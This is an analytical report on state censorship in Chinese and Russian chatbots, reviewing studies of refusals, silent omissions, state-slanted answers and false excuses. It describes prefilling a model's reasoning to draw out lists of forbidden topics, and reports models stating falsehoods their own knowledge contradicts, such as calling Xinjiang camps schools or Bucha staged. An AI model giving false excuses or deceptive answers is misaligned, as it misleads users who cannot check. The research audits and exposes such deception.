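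Filters on the user's question were consistent. When DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi or Doubao blocked a question, it did so in all five runs. All four blocked a Chinese-language question about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 and another about the meaning of "May 35th", a coded way of writing June 4. Filters on the model's answers were much less consistent. Of 349 cases in which a service blocked the answer to a question at least once, it did so in every run in only 29, probably because the model writes a somewhat different answer each time and the filter responds to its content.

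Some details suggest hasty work by companies more than careful instructions from officials. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked the same questions at the input stage in both Chinese scripts but a largely different set in English. Qwen blocked two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty in English but usually answered both in Chinese. DeepSeek withheld its answer about who leads China in at least four of the five runs in every language. The company probably blocked Xi's name to avoid the risk of an insulting answer, since it's hard to imagine an official ordering a chatbot not to name the president.

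The study covers only one week, so it can't show how quickly a company reacts to events. The China Media Project looked at this in August 2025, after police in the Sichuan city of Jiangyou beat people protesting the official response to a bullying case. By August 5, Weibo was refusing searches about the incident. The group entered "Jiangyou police" into chatbots on their makers' own websites. Kimi and Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 refused immediately, while DeepSeek started writing about the protests before its whole answer disappeared.

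The name Jiangyou sounds like the Chinese for "soy sauce", and internet users were writing that instead. Kimi had refused to discuss the bullying, but it gave some information when the group asked about the "soy sauce bullying incident", and so did Baidu's Ernie. This looks more like a newly blocked word than a blocked subject, though a general filter for protests and police violence might also have caught these questions. The chatbot's behavior doesn't show whether the word came from the regulator or from an employee who had noticed what Weibo was doing.

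### Lists drawn from the model itself

Within days of DeepSeek-R1's release, Rager and Bau (2025) tried to get the instructions out of the model, as they report in *Auditing AI Bias*. They used a technique called thought token forcing, in which anyone running the open-weight model can write the first words of its reasoning and let the model continue. When asked normally about the Tiananmen protests, the model said it did not know how to approach the question. When the researchers started its reasoning with "I know this", it described the protests, martial law and the deaths.

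They then supplied a longer opening, written as if the model were recalling that its fine-tuning forbids sensitive topics and starting a numbered list of things not to mention. The model continued the list with the 1989 protests, Falun Gong (a banned spiritual movement), Uighur separatists, and independence for Tibet, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Xinjiang. When they did the same in Chinese, the model instead listed misconduct by the government, misconduct by the Communist Party, and variations on these.

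In February 2026 the China Media Project applied the technique to Alibaba's Qwen3. It asked "What is China's international reputation?" and started the model's reasoning with "I need to remember my fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China", followed by a phrase about what to do in every answer and the number 1. The model continued with instructions to stay positive and constructive, focus on China's achievements, avoid criticism, give specific examples and write in English. It produced the same list on repeated tries, and the answer that followed contained nothing negative.

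The group then replaced China with the United States, Kenya and Belgium. For all three, the model listed using neutral and objective language. For Kenya and Belgium, but not the United States, it also listed avoiding political or sensitive topics. When the question was about human rights, the list for China included using positive language and not referring directly to Western countries or their standards, while the lists for the other countries included giving both positives and negatives.

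Such a list may be the model's invention rather than a leaked order. A language model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely. If the text refers to a set of instructions and stops after the number 1, the likely continuation is a list of instructions, whether or not real ones exist. The model could write a convincing list without inside knowledge, because its training data probably contains a lot of journalism about Chinese censorship. The English list from DeepSeek could have come from almost any newspaper article on the subject.

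The model may also never have been trained on the real instructions, since the guidelines that annotators follow needn't be in the fine-tuning data. In that case, even an accurate list would only be the model's description of its own habits. The mismatch between DeepSeek's English and Chinese lists makes it less likely that the model was reproducing a stored document.

Comparing countries makes the Qwen3 result stronger than a single list would be. The opening was the same apart from the country's name, so the wording alone can't explain why the model called for praise of China and neutrality about Belgium, and the difference must come from its training. The cause could be fine-tuning on the company's instructions, a lot of Chinese state media in the training data, or the fact that people write about Chinese propaganda guidelines but not Belgian ones. Running the same test on a model from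 outside China or adding Russia to the list of countries would help separate these explanations, but the China Media Project reports neither. It also doesn't compare Qwen3's answers with and without the supplied opening, and a model that has just written "avoid any negative or critical statements" will tend to follow that instruction. The group warns that the method is still being tested.

Rager and Bau also called the lists highly suggestive but wrote that they didn't yet understand the causal connection between a list and the model's behavior. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) later treated the listed topics as guesses to check. Their program forces the opening of a model's reply so that it names sensitive topics, then keeps up to ten from each reply and removes duplicates. For each new topic, the program has the model write six ordinary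 requests and submits them without the forced opening. If the model refuses at least half the time, the topic counts as refused and becomes the starting point for another round.

They first tried the program on Tulu 3, an open model whose safety training data is public and covers 36 topics. The program found 83 percent of them. Asking the model directly for its forbidden topics found 77 percent, so forcing added little on this model. On a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, though, only forcing brought out topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. DeepSeek made this model by further training Meta's Llama. The original Llama didn't refuse those topics, which is good evidence that the refusals came from DeepSeek's training.

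In 96 percent of the DeepSeek model's ordinary refusals, the reasoning section was empty or ended as soon as it began. If the model had consulted a list of rules before refusing, its reasoning would presumably show some trace of it. The refusals look more like memorized replies, and the numbered list seems to exist only when a researcher asks for it.

Confirming that a model refuses a topic doesn't show who wanted the refusal. Rager and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish deliberate training from an accidental side effect. In one of their cases, the American company Perplexity had retrained the DeepSeek model to remove its censorship, and at full precision the model discussed Tiananmen freely. But when the researchers ran a version compressed to save memory, it again refused ten groups of politically sensitive topics. Perplexity had been serving the compressed version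 to customers, so they were getting refusals about Chinese history that the company had tried to remove. Perplexity had fixed the problem by April 2025.

### Does the statute disclose the list?

A Chinese chatbot maker could argue that its loyalty isn't secret because Article 4 discloses it. Anyone who reads the article and knows a little about China can guess that the service won't discuss Tiananmen freely. On this view, the keyword list is a technical detail, like the word list in a spam filter. Publishing it would help people evade it, and few companies anywhere publish their filters in full.

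This argument works for the principal, because the state's claim on the model is written into public law and a user who knows the law knows whose interests the model serves. It is much weaker for the behavior. A statute discloses a specific restriction only if an informed reader could predict it, and people who had studied Article 4 would still not predict a ban on the phrase "150 years old" or a refusal to name the president. They also couldn't predict how much a chatbot will withhold, since services under the same article blocked from 6 to 78 percent of the same questions. The government has the most reason to keep the most sensitive entries unpublished.

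The statute discloses roughly what the list is for, but the list's contents stay secret. Users don't need those contents to be told whether a particular answer is complete. When Google launched a censored Chinese search engine in 2006, it told users when it had left out results but didn't publish what it had blocked. The Chinese government disliked even these notices. Batke and Edelson report that some Chinese search engines carried similar notices until 2016, when the companies began removing them.

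## Refusal, omission and promoted narrative

A search engine that tells users when it has removed results withholds information without misleading them. Chatbots usually carry out a state's wishes less honestly. They may refuse without explaining why, which users notice first, but they may also leave facts out, give the government's version of events or state something false. Researchers have measured all of these behaviors, mainly in Chinese models.

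### Withholding, misleading and lying

Withholding means not passing on information that someone has asked for. It isn't deceptive as long as that person can tell that something is missing. Misleading means causing someone to believe something false, which a speaker can do using only true statements. Philosophers commonly define lying as asserting what you believe to be false so that someone else will believe it.

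People disagree about whether language models have beliefs, so the definition of lying must be adapted for them. A model's false statement comes close to a lie when the model has the correct information, which it might show by answering correctly when asked in a different way. Any intention to deceive belongs to the people who trained the model.

For the earlier question about which newspapers the government closed last year, suppose it closed nine, all critical of the president.

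| Way of complying | Possible answer | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal with the true reason | "The Press Act forbids me to report on newspaper closures." | An answer exists and a law blocks it |
| Refusal with no reason or a false one | "Let's talk about something else," or "I have no information about that." | At best, that the subject is a problem; at worst, that there is nothing to know |
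| Silent omission | "The government closed the Courier, the Echo, the Mirror and the Star." | Four true names, which look like the whole list |
| Slanted framing | "The regulator restored trust in the press by withdrawing the licenses of nine irresponsible newspapers." | The right number, with the government's account of why |
| Assertion of what the model's own knowledge contradicts | "The government closed no newspapers last year." | Something false, from a model that can name all nine |

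The answers are ordered by how far each deceives a reader who has no other source, not by harm. A flat denial that anyone can easily check may do less damage than a partial list that nobody thinks to check. False excuses are hard to place in this order. If a chatbot has the names and answers "I have no information about that", the answer is a lie about the chatbot rather than the newspapers. The connection error that Qwen's website displayed instead of an answer about Xi Jinping was a false excuse of this kind.

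A refusal is hard censorship, and a silent omission is soft censorship. A promoted narrative is an answer that presents the state's account as fact, through either slanted framing or a false assertion.

Other researchers draw similar lines. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) analyzed 214,646 fact-checked claims and distinguished hiding, manipulating and fabricating information. Manipulation appeared in about a third of the claims, far more than hiding or fabrication. (Fact-checkers rarely get to check a fact that somebody left out, so the figure for hiding is probably too low.)

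*Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect deception from a model's internal activity, scores answers about China from 0 to 100. An answer that gives the government's position and independent reporting roughly equal weight scores between 31 and 50, which still counts as not deceptive. Answers that mainly present the government's position as established fact score above 50, and those that also dismiss well-documented allegations score above 70. Because the scale compares answers with what independent sources widely report, a high score shows that an answer is one-sided or wrong, but not that the model had better information.

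### Refusals and their reasons

Refusals are the easiest of these behaviors to count. Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, asked 14 models from the United States, China, Russia, France and Israel to describe 2,371 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. Refusals made up 3.3 percent of the 156,486 answers. The researchers sorted them into error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes itself. Error messages and canned replies suggest a separate filter. Composed refusals suggest fine-tuning, although some only mean that the model lacks information about the person.

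Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked about more sensitive subjects, putting 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, 100 times each. They drew the questions from Human Rights Watch reports, events that censors had suppressed on social media, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent of the time. ChatGLM was the only one of the four Chinese models released before the Interim Measures took effect. Its lower refusal rate is consistent with the law having increased refusals, but ChatGLM also has academic origins, and a single early model is weak evidence.

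The refusals quoted in these two studies suggest that something was wrong with the question and don't mention the true reason, a legal restriction. ChatGLM apologized that it could "only provide objective information". DeepSeek declined to describe Liu Xiaobo, the dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize, and added that its maker had created it to be "helpful and harmless".

A high refusal rate could reflect general caution, so *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether refusals depended on the place named in a request. It used 72 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as criticizing a policy or organizing a petition. Each had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6)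 refused 86.1 percent of the English requests about China, 24.0 percent of the foreign ones and 28.5 percent of the invented ones. Kimi, for example, drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city, but when the cities were Chinese it refused and pointed the user to official channels.

The four models also refused 59.7 percent of requests to help mobilize people, compared with 32.6 percent of those that only expressed an opinion. This held even for requests that supported the government. The models refused to help mobilize people in the government's favor more often (53.7 percent) than they refused to help someone criticize it on their own (41.7 percent). Liu and colleagues connect this to earlier research on Chinese social media, which found that censors tolerate a fair amount of criticism but suppress posts that could mobilize people.

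The models apparently could tell criticism from mobilization. When the researchers asked them to classify the requests instead of carrying them out, three of the four labeled criticism correctly about 95 percent of the time. Doubao refused to classify some of the requests. The extra refusals may come from the same fear of liability that Batke and Edelson found behind social media blocklists.

In Chinese, the same models often deflected instead of refusing outright. In about 23 percent of their answers to the political requests, they recommended official channels or hedged so heavily that the user got little help, compared with 2 percent in English. A deflection falls between a refusal and a silent omission, because someone who asked for a petition plan can see that it is missing, but the chatbot never states that it has declined. An audit that counts only refusals would miss these answers.

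### Every model refuses something

All chatbots refuse some political questions, and some Western models, like Chinese ones, refuse most often when asked about people from their home country or similar ones. Noels and colleagues found that Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about figures from the United States and other developed countries. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more often for Chinese figures than for others, and two Russian models refused most often for Russians.

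Comparisons of national averages are inconclusive. Liu and colleagues compared the average refusal rates of Chinese and American models on requests that could help an authoritarian government, such as asking for a plan to rig an election, and on similarly harmful requests that weren't political. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 points larger for the political requests, but this difference could easily have been due to chance, and it disappeared when the researchers left out GPT-4o and Gemini.

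Comparing how one model treats similar requests about different countries is more informative. The American models in the petition experiment refused 22.9 percent of requests about China and none about other countries. They also treated China differently, then, but the gap was much smaller than in the Chinese models. Their developers may have made them careful because activism in China can endanger the person asking, but the experiment didn't test this.

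In a similar comparison, *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) asked 19 models to write social media posts based on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 well-supported claims critical of China, for example that the Chinese military violently suppressed the 1989 protests. The table shows how often selected models wrote a post that kept the claim intact.

| Model | Uncontroversial facts | China-critical claims | Gap in points |
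|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 96% | 18% | 78 |
| Kimi K3 | 88% | 24% | 64 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96% | 41% | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% | 77% | 18 |
| GLM 5.2 | 99% | 92% | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70% | 83% | −14 |

Ten of the nineteen models had a gap of 10 points or less. OpenAI's models had gaps of 12 to 18 points, so a modest gap can arise without a Chinese mandate. The gaps for DeepSeek and Kimi are much harder to explain as general caution, because both models readily wrote posts on other political subjects. Kimi's maker, Moonshot, had a filter that blocked 55 of the 200 China-critical prompts.

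GLM 5.2 is the exception, even though its maker, Zhipu, is subject to the same Chinese law. An earlier version, GLM-4.5, immediately refused to answer when the China Media Project used Zhipu's own website to ask about the Jiangyou protests. The tests used different models and tasks, but Zhipu may block more on its website than in the model or the service it sells to developers. If so, the result of an audit could depend on which of these was tested.

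The objection is a good reason to distrust raw refusal counts, but it doesn't explain why a model would help with a petition in Canada and refuse to help with the same petition in China. The comparison doesn't show who wanted the difference or whether the user learned the reason for it. A Western company that gives a false excuse for a refusal deceives its users as much as a Chinese company that does the same.

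### What answers leave out

Every answer leaves something out, so a missing fact doesn't prove censorship. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models that can interpret images on 200 pictures, including the famous photograph of the man in front of the tanks. They listed in advance the facts that a faithful answer about each picture should contain. Seven Chinese and two non-Chinese models gave 21,708 answers in Chinese and English, some of them about altered pictures or a name without a picture. About 85 percent of the answers omitted an expected fact or got one wrong. The non-Chinese models did slightly worse than the Chinese ones, probably because small models often fail to recognize what a picture shows.

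Noels and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by comparing models with each other. A separate model checked whether each description credited or accused the person in connection with human rights, UN development goals or international crimes. The researchers counted an omission when a model left out a point that at least 80 percent of the models mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan refused few questions about Chinese figures but often omitted such points, so an audit of refusals alone would have made it look fairly open.

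The evidence for that is thin, though. In the English test on crimes, the models reached the 80 percent threshold for only nine of the 57 figures from China. Wenxiaoyan also writes short answers, which contain less. Claude, an American model, writes short answers too, and it had one of the higher omission rates. Most of the 14 models were Western, so their consensus reflects what Western models tend to mention.

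A model's written reasoning is better evidence, because it can show that the model had the material and left it out of the answer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* audited DeepSeek-R1 using 646 topics from China Digital Times, which archives material that Chinese censors have removed. The researchers asked the model in Chinese to comment on each topic. Only 12 topics produced an error message or an empty reply. For another 72, the reasoning used words from the topic but the answer used none of them. Neither happened with any of 20 comparison topics, such as the death of Queen Elizabeth II and global warming.

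The researchers also gave R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3, its base model, and compared the text V3 wrote with R1's own answers. R1's answers often lacked words that appeared in V3's text, such as "government", "objective" and "transparency". They used "innovation" and "enhance" more often, and both words are common in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

This second comparison is less convincing. V3 is a different model, so its text isn't necessarily what R1 would have written without censorship, and "innovation" is common in almost any policy writing. The 72 answers are stronger evidence, although a keyword count could wrongly flag an answer that used synonyms.

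### From refusal to reframing

Some answers replace the missing facts with other content. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it failed to convey the key points. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers met this definition, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 percent, were within the American models' range.

The inaccurate answers took several forms. One Chinese model disputed the question, replying that no official information in China identified Wei Jingsheng as a democracy activist. Another described internet censorship as lawful management that created a clean online space, without mentioning the Great Firewall, which blocks foreign websites. Another identified Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist who had contributed to nuclear weapons technology.

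The Liu Xiaobo answer may be an ordinary fabrication rather than censorship. Language models often invent biographies, and no government has an obvious reason to want this one. Pan and Xu treat such fabrications as signs of censorship, while Noels and colleagues exclude them from their count of refusals because a provider is unlikely to train a model to make things up. An answer that repeats the official account is better evidence of a state's influence. In January 2026, *DeepSeek for healthcare* reported that the model defended the suppression of parents protesting over lead poisoning in Shaanxi and justified limits on press coverage as a way to prevent "unnecessary social panic". This is slanted framing rather than a lie, because it defends a policy without denying the poisoning.

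Answers are harder to classify when governments dispute the question. Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. DeepSeek Chat passed five in Chinese and one in English, Qwen3 Max passed none in either language, and GPT-5.2 passed all of them in both. Ko concluded that the weaker English scores suggest deliberate propaganda aimed at foreigners, but ten questions are too few to support that.

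Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer could pass only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government, so a neutral description of the dispute could fail. Calling Taiwan a province of China as if nobody disagreed is a promoted narrative, but it isn't false in the same sense as denying that soldiers killed protesters in 1989.

Yang and colleagues looked for answers that advanced the Chinese government's account of a subject. For instance, models described tanks on Chang'an Avenue as a "military parade" and a detention facility as a vocational training center. Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen, refusals became less common and slanted answers became much more common.

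| Model | Refusals | Answers that advanced the official account |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 9.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 4.6% | 33.0% |

Yang and colleagues call a refusal "an honest signal" because a user who gets one knows to look elsewhere. A false excuse is less honest, but it doesn't give the user a wrong answer to believe. A fluent description of a military parade gives the user no reason to check. Simple software also misses most slanted answers. A search for typical refusal phrases found 73 percent of the refusals but under 5 percent of the slanted answers.

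The trend is consistent with Alibaba responding to the Chinese standard, which limits how often a model may refuse ordinary questions about China. But it covers only four small models, and the newest has a different architecture. The answers also became about four times as long, which leaves more room for slant, and the newer models may recognize more of the pictures. The rates are probably too low, because the AI judge that scored the answers missed more than half of the slanted ones that a majority of three human experts identified, although the experts often disagreed with each other too.

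### Can a false answer be sincere?

If a company trained a model only on books that describe the detention camps in Xinjiang as schools, the model would call them schools. This answer would be false, but it would be more like a mistake than a lie, because nothing the model had learned would contradict it.

Much of the slant probably comes from the training text. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19 models, asked to describe 3,991 prominent people, showed different sympathies depending on the model's region and the language of the question. Even American models differed on progressive values. Osmonbekov's *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Fortune, 2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers more favorable to Beijing in Chinese than in English. Yang and colleagues found the same effect in all nine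 models they tested. In the two non-Chinese models, the share of slanted answers rose from 1.6 percent in English to 6.4 percent in Chinese.

Pan and Xu found more refusals in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. That second difference shrank on 30 less sensitive topics. This suggests that training text is not the whole explanation, since refusals would then depend mainly on the language of the question. For slanted answers, however, Yang and colleagues found that language mattered at least as much as where the model came from. Both results fit the idea that refusals come mostly from the developer's own training and slant comes more from the text, though neither study can separate these causes.

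Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested more directly whether a censored model has information that its answers contradict. They started with 960 questions on 12 sensitive Chinese topics and selected 90 of those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. They then compiled over 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored American model, GPT-4.1 mini, and had another model check them.

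Both Qwen3 models in the study often gave false answers, such as the claim that the government "has always been committed to protecting and promoting" Uyghur cultural traditions. But they sometimes answered the same questions correctly. The researchers also gave the models further training that encouraged honesty in general. Over ten attempts at each question, the smaller model then produced 73 percent of the facts, up from 26 percent. The new training contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must already have had those facts.

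The models could also detect their own false answers. When the researchers presented an answer as another model's work, the Qwen3 model that had written it judged its truthfulness almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini did. Asking the models to confess worked less well, and the smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones.

These are probably the clearest cases of chatbots making claims that contradict their own knowledge. They are much better evidence than the numbered list of instructions that Qwen3 produced for the China Media Project, which the model could have invented. They don't show how often Qwen3 gives false answers overall, because the researchers chose questions that it answered badly. Larger models seem to have the same problem. DeepSeek-R1-0528, MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-397B all scored below 30 out of 100 for honesty on these questions.

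The Qwen3 models usually classified the official Chinese account of Xinjiang as false when the researchers asked them to judge it, so they didn't treat it and the account in foreign reporting as equally good. The models may still have absorbed both accounts, one from Chinese state media and one from foreign reporting, and be able to repeat either without believing it.

The sincerity objection therefore fails for many of the questions in this study. It may well hold for others, such as questions about a local protest that censors erased from the record before anyone abroad wrote about it. But the people who select a model's training data can also intend its ignorance. China's standard bars companies from using sources with too much content that harms the national image. A model trained on the remaining sources might have learned no other account, and its answer would still be sincere.

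## National assistants in Russia and other countries

A government could defend its own chatbot by comparing it to a state newspaper. Readers expect the newspaper to take the government's side, and nobody would call its editorials a secret loyalty. Similarly, if everyone knows whose model it is, users can allow for the slant, and the maker has nothing left to disclose. Russia is a good place to test this argument because its two best-known assistants come from companies with obvious ties to the state, and researchers have measured how both handle politics.

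### Who controls GigaChat and Alice

Sber, a state-controlled savings bank turned technology group, makes GigaChat. Yandex makes the assistant Alice and YandexGPT, the family of models behind it. *Russia’s AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026) describes Yandex as the country's largest private technology company until government-approved investors bought it. According to the paper, all the leading developers, including T-Bank and the phone company MTS, depend on state licenses, contracts and goodwill. Sber therefore answers to the state as its owner, while Yandex's private owners have strong reason not to offend it. People who remember Yandex as an independent search company may not know about the sale.

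Russia's assistants are Russian-owned but rely partly on Chinese technology. According to Kuteynikov and Popovets, Yandex built YandexGPT 5 Pro using the parameters of Alibaba's Qwen, and T-Bank and MTS also build on Qwen. Sber trains GigaChat from scratch, but its engineers say they modeled the architecture on DeepSeek's. A model built on borrowed parameters can inherit the Chinese developer's restrictions, whereas an architecture is only a plan for the computation and contains no opinions.

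It isn't clear whether that happened at Yandex. Noels and colleagues found that the Russian models refused questions about Chinese politicians at relatively high rates, but they tested an earlier version of YandexGPT, so Qwen may not have caused the refusals.

### Speech laws and the values check

Russian speech law was strict before chatbots became popular. In March 2022, shortly after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, parliament made spreading "false information" about the armed forces punishable by up to 15 years in prison. Other laws restrict "extremism" and the activities of "foreign agents", a label that the state attaches to critics. The lists of banned organizations and labeled people keep growing. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* explains that these changes make output filters attractive, since a company can update a filter much faster and more cheaply than retrain a model.

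The government's first draft of an AI law, published in March 2026, would have required developers of "sovereign" models to reinforce traditional values through fine-tuning and barred users from bypassing a model's built-in controls, T-invariant reports. The draft would also have made developers liable for illegal output that they should have foreseen, unless they had taken "exhaustive measures" to prevent it. Lawyers, businesses and even government-related organizations criticized the draft, and a much narrower bill replaced it in June. Vladimir Putin signed that bill on July 26, and it took effect on September 1.

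The law covers models with at least a billion parameters and creates two official statuses.

| Requirement | Sovereign model | National model |
|---|---|---|
| Russian company as developer | Yes | Yes |
| Foreign open-license components | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Answers generated and data stored in Russian-owned data centers in Russia | Yes | Yes |
| Check against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values" | Yes | Yes |

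When the bill appeared, SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026) predicted that Sber would qualify for sovereign status and Yandex for national status. bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* questioned whether most Russian models could qualify as sovereign, because they rely heavily on Chinese ones.

The values, which the March draft listed, come from a 2022 presidential decree. They include patriotism, service to the Fatherland, collectivism and historical memory, but also human rights, mercy and justice. A developer can't work out from this list what its chatbot should tell someone who asks about a bombed hospital. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad. Here’s what it’s really selling* points out that the law doesn't list forbidden prompts or dictate answers either. The Atlantic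 Council expects developers to avoid risk by refusing requests, omitting disputed facts or using official terms. In April 2026 Alexander Shoitov, the deputy minister of digital development, said that AI should have censorship mechanisms that act on both the user's question and the model's answer.

The check is voluntary, according to BFM.ru's *В России ИИ можно будет проверить на духовность и нравственность* (2026), which cites the newspaper Vedomosti. A developer that passes gains access to state support and public contracts. The pressure to take the check may grow. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma*, a law firm's summary by Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026), explains that from March 2027 the government can name cases in which only sovereign or national models may be used. The explanatory note mentions state information systems, but the list could grow. Foreign models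 remain legal in other cases. The AI law therefore doesn't strictly compel a political slant, because a company can legally skip the check. However, the speech laws require silence on some subjects, whether or not the developer wants sovereign or national status for its model.

### A public rule with a closed exam

Vedomosti reported in August that the ministry was drafting the procedure with the agency responsible for technical security and the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Developers would disclose their filtering mechanisms. Accredited laboratories would question the model using a benchmark, a standard set of questions with reference answers, and try to bypass its safeguards before the ministry made its decision.

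Officials and companies disagreed about whether to publish the test questions. Salov (2026), in *Нейросети пропустят через духовно-нравственный фильтр*, retells a report in the newspaper Kommersant about a government meeting where this was discussed. The FSB wanted to keep the questions secret so that developers couldn't train their models to pass. Companies replied that they release new versions every few weeks and that retesting each one blind would slow them down severalfold. Someone proposed a compromise: an open benchmark for practice and a closed one for the final exam, on the same topics but with different wording.

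Kommersant's sources said Yandex had presented the idea for the benchmark. Yandex denied this in RIA Novosti's *"Яндекс" рассказал о подготовке концепции проверки ИИ на духовные ценности* (2026) and said it had only argued that the contents should be open.

The ministry published draft rules for the two statuses in late November, as Sostav's *Минцифры разработало правила регулирования и развития ИИ в России* (2026) reported. Its draft procedure for the values check followed, according to TV Rain's *Минцифры разработало правила проверки ИИ-моделей в России на соответствие традиционным ценностям* (2026). Penalties were also still missing when the Association of European Businesses summarized the act in *Russia adopted its first AI law*.

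The FSB has a point, since any benchmark loses value once developers train on its questions. But the reference answers matter more to the public than the questions do. If the practice set includes them, anyone can see which account of the war a model must give to pass. If both sets stay closed, only officials and laboratories will know the political content of a public mandate.

### What the assistants answer

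The broadest study, by Noels and colleagues, compared 14 models. GigaChat and YandexGPT refused very often in Russian, and YandexGPT also did so in Spanish. Both sometimes gave canned replies, and YandexGPT also generated many refusals itself. When asked in Russian about Hunter Biden, the former US president's son, YandexGPT replied that many websites had information on the subject and linked to Yandex's search page. It also left out widely reported points more often than most models, though its short answers may explain some of that.

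In a newer test, Policy Genome, a project founded by Ihor Samokhodskyi, asked six chatbots directly about the war, using seven questions based on Russian propaganda claims. It published the answers in January 2026. According to Res Publica, the researchers asked the questions in English, Ukrainian and Russian, and two evaluators scored the 126 answers. The European Leadership Network's *The AI lens of cognitive warfare* reports that Alice endorsed the Kremlin's claims in 86 percent of its Russian answers and never refused to answer. In English it refused 86 percent of the same questions. When Samokhodskyi asked in Russian who had started the war, Alice answered that Ukraine had, with Western backing. It also described the massacre of civilians in Bucha as staged.

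The 86 percent figure represents six of seven answers, too few to establish a rate for Alice in general. Still, the difference between no refusals in Russian and six in English is too large to attribute to chance. Noels and colleagues, by contrast, found the most refusals in Russian, but they asked about politicians, used an older model and didn't go through the Alice app. Yandex may have replaced refusals with promoted narratives since then, as seems to have happened across successive versions of Qwen, or the older model might have endorsed the same claims if asked about them.

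Samokhodskyi, in *Auditing AI in the Age of Conflict and Propaganda*, says the audit doesn't try to prove intent or establish causes. That caution is justified, because Western models' answers also vary with language. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT, Claude and Gemini models assessed twenty statements about the war in 112 languages. Their answers leaned further toward Russia in the official languages of countries where the public views Russia more favorably and the government gives Ukraine less support. Russian-language text could therefore account for some of Alice's slant. A filter or fine-tuning better explains the English refusals, since a model that had only absorbed Russian media wouldn't be expected to refuse questions in English.

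These tests show much less about how the assistants describe President Putin or Crimea. Noels and colleagues group politicians by birthplace, so they give no separate refusal rate for Putin, and published measurements on Crimea seem to be even scarcer.

Some of the censorship is clumsy. *Generic visuality of war?* (2025) compared the American image generator Midjourney with Kandinsky, Sber's equivalent. Midjourney produced a picture for every prompt about the war, while Kandinsky blocked 49 percent of them. Some of the blocked prompts used the official Russian description and asked for the "liberation" of Ukrainian cities. A system designed to spread the Kremlin's account would have drawn those pictures, so Sber probably blocked the whole subject to be safe, much as Chinese companies do when they write their own keyword lists. *GigaChat Family* (2025) describes a "censorship filter" in GigaChat's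 service for programmers, meant to reduce inappropriate content.

Ordinary users get less candor. T-invariant asked Alice about *Summer in a Pioneer Tie*, a best-selling novel about two boys who fall in love at a Soviet summer camp. The book had been caught up in the state's campaign against "LGBT propaganda". Alice replied that it didn't know enough about the book to answer. That excuse is false, because indirect questions can draw out real information before the filter stops the answer. When asked whether it had such a filter, Alice avoided the question and suggested that it was improper to ask. This is one outlet's experience with one book, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the product openly speaks for the state.

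### Models built for language and autonomy

A government can have good reasons to want its own model. Developers in California have little commercial interest in smaller languages, and a country that relies on foreign services can lose access to them. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are already unavailable from Russian internet addresses. GigaChat's developers built a tokenizer specifically for Russian. A tokenizer splits text into pieces for the model, and this one lets GigaChat process Russian more efficiently. Noels and colleagues documented the Russian refusals but still recommend investing in home-grown AI, because a wider choice of models would expose users to more points of view.

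This case is weaker for Russia than for many countries. Kuteynikov and Popovets note that Russian models rank well outside the top ten even on Russian-language leaderboards, so people who only want a model that writes good Russian can use a foreign one. Autonomy is a better argument, but Russian developers still depend on parameters from Chinese models and on foreign chips. Neither aim requires the values check. Russia could drop it, keep the rules on ownership and data centers, and be just as technologically independent.

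India's program covers only the technical part of sovereign AI. The Global Network Initiative lists "sovereign AI" under investment, as the development of a country's own computing capacity. India is funding a domestic chip and a subsidized market for computing time, and its tenders carry "local content" requirements, which concern where the equipment comes from, not what a model may say.

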